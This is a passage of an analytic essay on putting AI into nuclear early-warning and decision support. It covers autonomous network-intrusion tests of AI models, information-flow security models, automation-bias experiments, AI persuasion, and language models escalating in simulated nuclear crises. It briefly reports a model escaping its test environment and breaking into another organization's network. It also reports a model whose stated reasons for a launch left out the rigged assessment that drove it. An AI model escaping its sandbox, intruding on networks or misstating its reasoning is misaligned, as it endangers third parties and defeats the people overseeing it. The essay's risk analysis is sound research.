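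The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human or AI defenders watched the network. Zorz adds that one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest patches. A router mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, however, that the models had no internet access and that the institute considers the result a lower bound on their abilities.

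Results on other tests are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges using real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the most difficult class. Models are still improving quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier, weakly defended network, and it did so in only three of ten attempts. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also describes at least one real case, in July, when a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's working network.

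Zero Energy did not include an air gap or a diode, and it resembled a small company's Windows network more than a missile command system. It therefore does not show that an AI could break into NC3, or that physical barriers would hold. It does provide evidence about logical separation, where the divisions inside a network depend on software and settings. The models got past these divisions every time, and the designers had made a mistake in one of the settings despite expert review. A wrong setting cannot make a diode send data backwards, because the receiving computer has no light source to transmit through the fibre.

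Avin and Amadae argued in 2019 that no computer system is perfectly secure, and that defences work by making an attack too costly or risky to be practical. They predicted that automation could lower the cost enough to make some secure systems insecure. At about $168 a run, a hundred attempts on a network like Zero Energy would cost around $17,000, which is trivial for a state. Cheap computation helps much less with getting an agent into a missile base. But it may help attackers cross an air gap in other ways, such as by finding flaws in a supplier's software before delivery, so operators of physically separated networks still need to inspect what goes into them.

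The router mistake makes Zero Energy a weaker test of outside attacks but more relevant to an advisory model that runs on the critical network. Such a model would start inside the network, much as the two OpenAI models did. Its owners would not tell it to attack anything, and they could give it narrower permissions and watch it closely. But if someone tampered with it, or it pursued a task in an unintended way, only logical barriers would separate a model capable of hacking from the other machines. If the same model were instead on the receiving side of an outward diode, it would have no electronic path to them.

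## How advice crosses a boundary through a person

An outward data diode stops an AI tool from sending errors into a protected network, but an officer can still read the tool's screen and type what it shows into a console on that network. This is informational coupling, in which one system influences another through what people read or the data they load, without a direct electronic link.

An AI tool is informationally coupled to a warning or launch system if it can affect the system only through a person's actions, and if changing its output while everything else stayed the same would change how likely that person is to take a given action on the system. Coupling doesn't require anyone to make a mistake, since an officer who rightly follows good advice also transmits the tool's influence.

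Engineers need to distinguish this coupling from other connections because the remedies differ.

| Connection | How the influence travels | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Informational coupling | A person reads the output, or loads a file that contains it, and acts | The person declines to act on it |
| Cyber intrusion | An attacker uses an electronic path that the owners did not authorize | Fixing the flaw or removing the path |
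| Shared component | Both systems depend on the same processor, power supply or clock | Separate hardware |
| Wired control link | The output works as a command without anyone's decision | Cutting the link or adding a verified monitor |

An attacker can combine a network intrusion with officers' trust in a model, for instance by corrupting the model on the network where it trains and then relying on officers to trust its output. An attacker may also be able to influence officials without breaking into a network. Avin and Amadae describe a scenario in which one country profiles another's officials and tests tailored messages on them, to make them less likely to respond to an ambiguous situation with nuclear weapons.

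### Noninterference and the officer's keystrokes

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives computer scientists a precise definition of having no influence at all, called noninterference. One group of users, which can include programs, does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Let *w* be the full sequence of commands that all users have given a system, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible sequence *w* and every user *u* in H:

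what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after purge(*w*)

Suppose a radar reports a track, an AI tool displays "attack", and an officer enters an attack report that appears on a commander's screen. To test whether the tool interferes with the commander, an analyst deletes the tool's message from the sequence and keeps everything else, including the officer's report. The commander's screen shows the same thing as before, so the tool passes the test.

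The tool passes because the purge deletes its message but keeps the officer's keystrokes, which assumes the officer would have typed the same report without seeing the word "attack". Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users can get information outside the system and do not try to describe it, but they also intend their approach to cover systems that are partly or entirely manual. An analyst could therefore treat the officer as a component whose output depends on what is on the screen. Deleting the tool's message would then change the report in some cases, and the tool would fail. How informative it is to prove that an AI tool cannot interfere with a nuclear network therefore depends on where the system's boundary is drawn.

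Complete noninterference would be the wrong goal for an adviser, because advice that could never change a decision would be useless. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld distinguish two kinds of integrity in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*. One requires trusted output to be independent of untrusted input, which rules out useful advice. The other requires only that some chosen condition always holds. A warning centre could require, for example, that a track appear on two displays that the AI has not processed before any attack report goes out. The AI could then affect how quickly officers notice an attack, but it could not produce a report by itself.

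### Biba's rule against reading down

Unlike noninterference, which concerns what users see, the Biba model deals directly with trusted people and programs that rely on untrusted data. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, set out the model, which is now named after the paper's author. It gives each piece of data an integrity level based on how much its sabotage could damage national security, and each program a level based on how far its user can be trusted not to commit sabotage.

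Under the model's strict policy, a program may change only data at or below its own level, which prevents direct sabotage. It may read only data at or above its own level, which prevents indirect sabotage. The MITRE report compares direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poisoning someone's food.

The policy was designed for programs, but it shows the problem clearly when applied to a person. An officer who reads an AI tool's output and then writes an attack report would have to satisfy:

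level of the report ≤ level of the officer ≤ level of the AI output

An attack report needs a very high level, while the output of a tool that nobody can fully verify should have a low one. No level for the officer satisfies both conditions. The only solutions are to build the tool to the same standard as the warning system, keep the officer from reading its output, or relax the rule.

MITRE described two ways to relax the strict policy. Under the low-water mark policy, the reader's level drops to that of the least trusted data read so far. An officer who glanced at the AI's screen could no longer sign an attack report, and a colleague who had not seen the screen would have to take over. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything but must validate what it reads before using it. MITRE recommended the strict policy in general and considered the ring policy a reasonable alternative where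 the strict one was too cumbersome.

Relaxations of this kind are common because the strict rule is hard to follow in practice. Shankar, in *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications*, notes that many trusted programs must accept some untrusted input to work at all. An officer who reads AI advice is in the same position. Under the ring policy, the officer in effect acts as a trusted checker, so the protection depends on how well the officer checks the advice.

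The Biba model targets malicious changes and, as MITRE acknowledges, does little to prevent accidental ones. That limit matters because an AI model can be wrong about a missile track without having been sabotaged. Tracing who reads what is still useful, because an accidental error can follow the same path as a deliberate one.

### What a trusted checker needs

A person checking a tool's output needs enough time to do more than read it. The tool may produce a judgment in a second, but comparing that judgment with a radar display and telephoning the sensor site could take several minutes, and a missile attack would allow half an hour or less.

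Extra time helps little without independent evidence. A check is informative only if its result would probably depend on whether the tool was right. Asking the same tool to look again may fail this test, because whatever caused its first error is still there. Looking at a map that the tool has already cleaned up may fail it too. Irvine and Levin argue in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* that a secure computer used through ordinary office software is trustworthy only for data whose integrity is no higher than that of the software. By the same reasoning, an officer who views an excellent radar's data through an AI display has evidence no better than the display.

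The officer must also be free to reject the tool's advice. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, a tired officer has a reason to agree. An officer should be able to withhold a report when the tool shows an attack, or raise an alarm when it does not, without having to prove that the tool is wrong.

Even so, calling the officer "trusted" does not make the check reliable. MITRE expected developers to verify that a program under the ring policy validated its inputs properly, and nobody can verify a person in that way. Goguen and Meseguer avoid the idea of a trusted process because they consider it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt part of a system from the rules. They prefer to state exactly how that part may interact with the rest. For a warning officer, that would mean specifying which reports the officer may send and what evidence each one needs.

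### A small average and a large effect

Engineers might hope to make the coupling harmless by limiting how much information gets through. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines a measure of this called contamination, which is the number of bits of information about untrusted inputs that reach trusted outputs. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A designer might accept a little contamination, for instance by combining trusted and untrusted sensors if the untrusted ones cannot distort the result too much.

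Here is an invented example. An AI tool examines ambiguous sensor events and displays "attack" in 2 per cent of them. The officer on duty reports an attack in 30 per cent of those cases and in 0.5 per cent of the rest. In 10,000 events, the results would be:

| AI output | Events | Officer reports an attack | Officer does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Anything else | 9,800 | 49 | 9,751 |
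| Total | 10,000 | 109 | 9,891 |

For each of the four combinations of output and response, the information shared in a single event is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the chance of that response given the output, divided by the overall chance of that response. When "attack" is followed by a report, this is log₂(0.30 / 0.0109), or about 4.8 bits. Multiplying each combination's figure by how often it occurs, and adding the results in the order of the table, gives the average:

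0.0287 − 0.0070 − 0.0055 + 0.0084 ≈ 0.025 bits per event

That is one-fortieth of the information in a coin toss. The average is small mainly because the tool rarely displays "attack". When it does, the word makes the officer 60 times more likely to report an attack, and more than half of all attack reports follow it. Even if the officer reported an attack exactly when the tool did, the average would be only about 0.14 bits.

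Smith raised a related objection to averages in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), a paper on leaks of secrets. Suppose one program reveals an entire 64-bit password one time in eight, and another always reveals 8 of the 64 bits. Both leak about 8 bits on average. A thief with one guess would succeed at least one time in eight against the first program, but only about once in 72 quadrillion attempts against the second. The rare bad case also matters far more than the average in nuclear warning.

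A narrow channel can therefore have a large effect. Even if a cross-domain guard reduced the tool's messages to a single yes or no, all of the influence in this example would still get through. Clarkson and Schneider also define contamination for a single run of a program, and suggest that a monitor could use this measure to limit contamination during the run. The single-run measure is more suitable here because it gives 4.8 bits for the event that matters.

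The factor of 60 could still overstate the tool's influence. The tool may display "attack" mostly when the radar picture already looks alarming, so the officer might have reported an attack anyway. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, distinguishes information that two parts of a system merely share from information that flows from one to the other, and warns that causes are tricky to handle in such models. To measure influence, researchers would have to show officers the same events while randomly varying the tool's output, as some experiments on reliance do.

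### Six ways to influence a reader

The word "attack" on a screen is easy to notice, but other forms of coupling are less obvious because they affect what an officer looks at, or whether the officer looks at all. The nuclear examples below are hypothetical.

| Form | Nuclear example | What could reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A tool sorts 40 heat detections by how likely each is to be a missile, and analysts have time to check only the top five | Checking a few lower entries at random |
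| Filtering | A tool removes tracks it classifies as space debris before analysts see them | A display of the unfiltered tracks |
| Summarizing | A language model condenses reports about an adversary's submarines and drops the word "unconfirmed" | The original reports |
| Setting thresholds | A tool recommends that an alarm should respond to fainter heat sources during a crisis, and an officer enters the new setting | A log of each change and the false alarms that followed |
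| Framing options | A planning tool describes waiting as "losing the land-based missiles" and not as "keeping the submarines" | A second description of the same option |
| Staying silent | A tool gives no alert for an unfamiliar kind of missile, and the officer on duty takes this as an all-clear | Regular tests and a separate alarm |

Most of these forms already exist in conventional military software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people by risk and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. The company Primer markets software that filters music and other interference out of intercepted Russian audio, then translates and summarizes the speech. Palantir's MetaConstellation notifies users when incoming data meet conditions they have set. Other decision-support systems rank possible courses of action.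 Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, even when humans make the whole decision.

Filtering and silence are especially hard to detect because nothing appears on the screen for an officer to question. Clarkson and Schneider use a separate measure, suppression, for information that should have reached an output but did not. A filter can suppress a real missile track without adding any false statement. In the invented example above, the tool did not display "attack" in 98 per cent of events. If officers without the tool would have reported an attack in 1 per cent of those events, its silence would have halved the number of reports. Some of the missing reports might have been false alarms, but others might have been warnings of real attacks, so this form of coupling threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

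A tool outside a warning centre can also have such effects. Avin and Amadae include the simulators that planners use to test strategies, and even the computer networks that bring news to civilian officials. They admit that a complete route from one of these systems to an unauthorized launch is hard to describe. It is easier to imagine a misled president authorizing a mistaken launch.

### The comparison with human analysts

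A fair objection is that all intelligence works this way, since human analysts also rank, filter and summarize, and a commander cannot check most of what their reports leave out. Under Biba's strict policy, a general could not read a report from a less trusted source and then issue a more trusted one. Purdue University's lecture slides *CS590U Access Control* add that a person can put bad data into a system without having read any, so integrity always requires some trust in people.

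This objection defeats any argument that AI advice is unacceptable simply because it influences a decision. It also means that the tool should be compared with the people and older software it would replace or assist, both of which also make mistakes. But a machine-learning tool differs from a human analyst in several ways that make its errors harder to catch.

One difference is that many people may rely on the same model. Suppose five analysts judge an ambiguous track separately, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five instead follow one model that is as accurate as each of them, the majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Real analysts share training, briefings and assumptions, so their errors are not fully independent, but they are unlikely to misread the same unusual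 track at the same moment for exactly the same reason. A commander who hears five matching opinions therefore needs to know how many of them came from one model.

The faster a tool produces assessments, the smaller the share that officers can check, unless the warning centre adds staff or limits the output. If a tool produces 60 assessments an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one properly, the officer can check 12 and must accept or ignore the other 48. Speed can also help in a crisis, because a tool that finds the important track in seconds leaves the officer more time to examine it. However, commanders may use that time to demand an earlier answer instead.

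A model is also harder to question about its reasons than a human analyst. A commander can ask an analyst where a report came from, how reliable that source has been, and what would change the analyst's mind. A simple classifier gives only a score. Newer systems can answer questions, and Palantir says MetaConstellation's users can ask it in plain English to clarify its outputs. But the same system generates the answer, which may be plausible without matching how the system reached its conclusion. Human analysts can also misdescribe their own reasoning, but a commander can check what they say by calling their sources.

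A model is easier to examine than a person in one respect. Engineers can run a frozen model on thousands of recorded events, changing one detail at a time to see what alters the result, while an analyst would remember the earlier versions and get tired. This is a good reason to test a model extensively before a crisis, but such testing gives little help to an officer who has ten minutes to judge one unfamiliar track.

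An idea in MITRE's 1977 report could help that officer. In an audit version of the low-water mark policy, the computer records the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced each file, but doesn't block anything. A warning centre could label its reports in a similar way, so that a commander would know if an AI tool had ranked, filtered or summarized any of the evidence. MITRE cautioned that such an audit reveals contamination only after it has happened, but a warning centre could send the label with the report, before anyone had acted on it. Staff would have to record every tool they had used, including those that returned no results.

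## How far people follow machine advice

An officer passes on an AI tool's error only if they accept its advice. In experiments, most people accept some of a machine's advice and reject the rest. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Either could do harm in a warning centre by leading an officer to believe a false alarm or dismiss a real attack.

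### Cockpit simulators and enemy aircraft

Psychologists began measuring automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simple simulated flying task. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and was meant to flag anything that needed a response. These students missed 41 per cent of the events the computer failed to flag, while students without a computer missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent of its users followed the recommendation, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

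*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the same question in a national security setting, with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times, and then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

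Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But the adviser was often right, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake.

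*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of civilians followed it, after adjustment for age, skill at the task and other differences.

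Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. That rate is probably inflated, because their civilian total of 1,592 rounds seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the AI. The total is close to the roughly 1,580 rounds expected if 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45 per cent of them.

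### A simulated false alarm

In *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis project, Tao studied a task closer to deciding on a nuclear strike than identifying an aircraft is. Each of 113 people read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators for each. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned the outcome.

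In the fifth crisis the indicators were not alarming, but some participants also had an AI assessment that Tao had rigged to put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommend a strike. Of the people whose AI had seemed reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 per cent launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI.

Those percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people and 3 of 34, which are small numbers to support a threefold difference. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Tao also had no group that received the same assessment from a human analyst, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general, not specifically to a machine.

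### Soldiers and advisers who distrust AI

Other studies have found people reluctant to follow AI. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in the Schneier on Security blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers had set out to test fears of automation bias, but they found strong evidence of aversion to the AI, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. One of the blog's readers wondered whether the personnel were more careful because researchers were watching. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to the experiments that found too much trust.

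*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise on AI in NC3 run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds, the AI's tasks grew from merging data to supporting decisions and choosing targets, and adversaries attacked the decision-support systems. Players discounted the AI tools' output and had more confidence in human sources.

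The players' distrust depended partly on the task. They had few objections to an algorithm for limiting casualties, but many to one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some would have kept the tools running in a crisis to measure their accuracy, but would not have used the results. Policymakers tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand, whether or not it was technically realistic. Several players also warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

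This discussion exercise is useful evidence because its setting was so close to the real one. However, Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the gap in confidence. AI researchers took part and raised many of the technical doubts, and the organizers think decision-makers without that background might have behaved very differently. Their report came out only three months after ChatGPT, so few of the policymakers had probably had much practice with modern AI.

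In a survey reported in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), US service members doubted the merits of teaming with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how closely regulators oversaw it.

The best-known real case of distrust is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged the report a false alarm. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He might have found it much harder to disbelieve a system with ten years of accurate service.

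### What makes people trust or distrust

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. This effect can cancel out an improvement in the tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 100 cases and officers catch 95 per cent of its errors, so an error gets through once in 2,000 cases. If a better tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases, but officers have relaxed and catch only half its errors, an error still gets through once in 2,000 cases.

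People also rely more on advice when the task is harder. In the nine-country experiment, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined poorer views of the aircraft with time limits, so they do not isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants who had done well in practice relied less on the adviser, with each extra correct practice answer lowering the chance of switching by about one percentage point.

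People also respond to how much confidence others have in the tool, though not always. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The matched civilians barely responded to either description.

The prospect of blame can lead people either to override a machine or to defer to it. Kahn and colleagues note that people generally blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for harm caused by action. This may help explain why the Israeli personnel resisted advice to strike when many bystanders were at risk. The same instinct could make a warning officer too willing to trust a tool that gives no alert, because raising an alarm would mean taking action. Rules can reverse these incentives. Petrov received an official reprimand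 for not following protocol, even though his judgment had been correct.

### Advice that can argue

The AI in the aircraft experiments gave a one-word answer, but a language model can also give reasons for its answer and reply to objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several such models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On British policy questions, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

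The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones did. A commander could therefore mistake a long, detailed AI briefing for a well-supported one.

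Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections but hardly at all for a nuclear alert, where the decision would come within minutes. However, the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is more time than a president might be able to spare during an attack.

Hidden persuasion has been much weaker in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). A single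 openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

One reason hidden persuasion had less effect is that 40 per cent of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the chatbot influenced only the other 60 per cent, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06. That is still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so a few passing remarks are evidently less persuasive than a sustained argument.

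An earlier test on the same platform is more relevant to an advisory tool. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to be positive about the subject or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Officers would likewise consult a warning tool about the subject on which it might be biased, but unlike the participants, they would have sensor data to compare with its advice.

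### What models recommend in simulated nuclear crises

The content of a model's advice matters if people follow it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

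| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne had built in random accidents that sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. Both times, though, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

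GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a format closer to advice, asking eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended use in more than 2 per cent of answers.

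Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model could use nuclear weapons in each. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still far below the rate Payne observed. The models' role probably matters too, because Payne's models were trying to win and the benchmark's were giving advice.

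The benchmark's most important result for an advisory tool may be that the models were inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asked only once would not see this. Repeating a question and showing the spread of answers would help, but consistent answers can still favour escalation. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

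On average, models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when they advised the United States (about 10 per cent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. For three of the eight models, the rate rose by up to 8.3 percentage points when the scenario included extra sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Staff could therefore influence a model's recommendation by how they describe a crisis, perhaps without meaning to.

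Simulations have serious limits as evidence about real crises. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. A model may also behave differently once engineers have given it particular instructions and data, and newer models may differ from those tested. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear states and argue that nobody yet knows why such models escalate. The organizers of a wargame for defence attachés warn in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) that an AI adversary can also seem too rational and underrepresent the psychology of real leaders.

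### Which remedies have worked

The largest measured improvement came from letting people see the tool fail. In Tao's experiment, a third group's AI gave an absurdly high warning in one of the four practice crises. In the final crisis, 9.1 per cent of this group launched a strike, compared with 31.4 per cent of those whose AI had never failed. But the final crisis came within minutes of the failure, and the lesson might fade over months of uneventful duty. The final crisis was also a false alarm, so the experiment did not test whether people who have seen a tool fail would ignore a correct warning. Training exercises should include both false and correct warnings.

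Broader military education may help, and the West Point cadets are the best evidence for it. But Kahn and colleagues could not randomly assign people to West Point, and acknowledge that they cannot prove the training caused the difference. The cadets were also already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the survey three years after the civilians.

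There is less evidence on the effects of showing uncertainty. Cadets made good use of a statement about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, while the matched civilians did not. Such a statement describes the adviser as a whole, so an officer cannot use it to decide whether to doubt a particular warning. A confidence score for each warning would be more useful, but only if it stayed accurate when the input was unfamiliar.

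Asking people to make their own judgment before they see the machine's is a promising idea. Participants did this in both aircraft experiments, but neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much it helped. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs, which made participants think before accepting an AI's suggestion about food, reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. In a warning centre, one officer could assess the radar data while a colleague looked at the AI's output, so that the independent judgment would add little time.

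Explaining an AI's recommendations has mixed effects. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. This helps when officers trust a good tool too little, but an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice could also make them accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that encourage people to verify the output independently.

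An explanation may also be false. Tao gave the fifth crisis to GPT-3.5, a much older language model, ten times with the rigged AI assessment and ten times without it. The model launched nine times with the assessment and never without it. In five of the nine launches, it cited the warning data as the reason and did not mention the assessment. These results are also a reason not to rely on a second model to check the first, unless the second has no access to the first one's output.

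Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting an AI to human length and speed made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Short answers would also be easier to check in a crisis, though a strict length limit could remove a qualification the reader needs.

### From the laboratory to a warning centre

None of these experiments can establish how often people would follow machine advice in real nuclear warning. Tao suggests that automation bias might be weaker there because officers would take more care when the stakes were real, and senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and complexity could make it stronger, as could having years of good experience with a tool rather than four practice rounds. Unlike Tao's participants, warning officers also work in teams and do not decide whether to strike.

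The comparisons within each experiment are more likely to apply to officers than the percentages are. A long record of accuracy will probably make a tool's rare errors harder to catch, and officers will probably rely on the tool more when the other evidence is poor. Both conditions are likely in missile warning, where a tool might run for years without a serious mistake and then encounter a real or apparent attack unlike anything in its training data.

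Even the best of these results falls far short of the standards for nuclear weapons. If officers followed wrong advice 8 per cent of the time, as the cadets did, their checks would reduce a tool's errors by a factor of about 12. To keep the remaining errors within one in a million, the limit for a warhead in an accident, the tool could be wrong no more than about once in 80,000 cases. A second officer reading the same screen would probably reduce errors by much less than another factor of 12.

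## Should early warning and decision support count as surety-critical?

Officers will not catch all of a warning tool's mistakes, so some specialists want stricter standards for the tool itself. US surety rules cover the weapon and its delivery system, while separate, partly secret rules cover the sensors and software that might lead a president to order a launch. The best evidence on whether this separation is wise comes from past false alarms and from how reactor and aircraft regulators treat instruments that people have to rely on.

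### Where the US rules stop

The Department of Defense's surety instruction calls the safety, security and control of nuclear command and control "of paramount importance" but leaves the rules to a classified directive. The instruction defines command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but it may fall outside that definition because a radar that reports a missile does not exercise authority.

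The instruction requires the military services to certify software, equipment and people before they take part in nuclear operations, and to keep checking them against the four surety standards. It mentions independent testing of command systems' cybersecurity and of whether these systems would survive in a realistic conflict. It does not specify what a missile-warning program must pass before entering service, so an outsider cannot compare the two kinds of certification.

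More information is public about the early 1980s, just after NORAD's computers produced a series of false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater complained that the military bought its warning computers under the same procedures as computers for payroll and leave records. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The GAO blamed the 1980 alarms partly on a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings.

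Engineers then inspected more than 3,000 wires, added error-detecting codes to messages, and built a $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. Four years later, GAO (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that its central command post had yet to receive an uninterruptible power supply. The repairs were sensible, but most of them followed a failure, whereas surety engineers try to rule out failures before a weapon enters service.

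### The case for leaving warning outside

The argument for the present line has three steps:

1. Every critical signal starts with a deliberate human act.
2. A warning system only informs the person who acts.
3. A false warning is therefore not a surety failure, because any launch that follows it is one that an authorized person ordered.

There is also a good practical reason to keep early warning separate from surety-critical functions. A weapon is safe when it does nothing, but a warning system that gives no alert during a real attack has failed dangerously.

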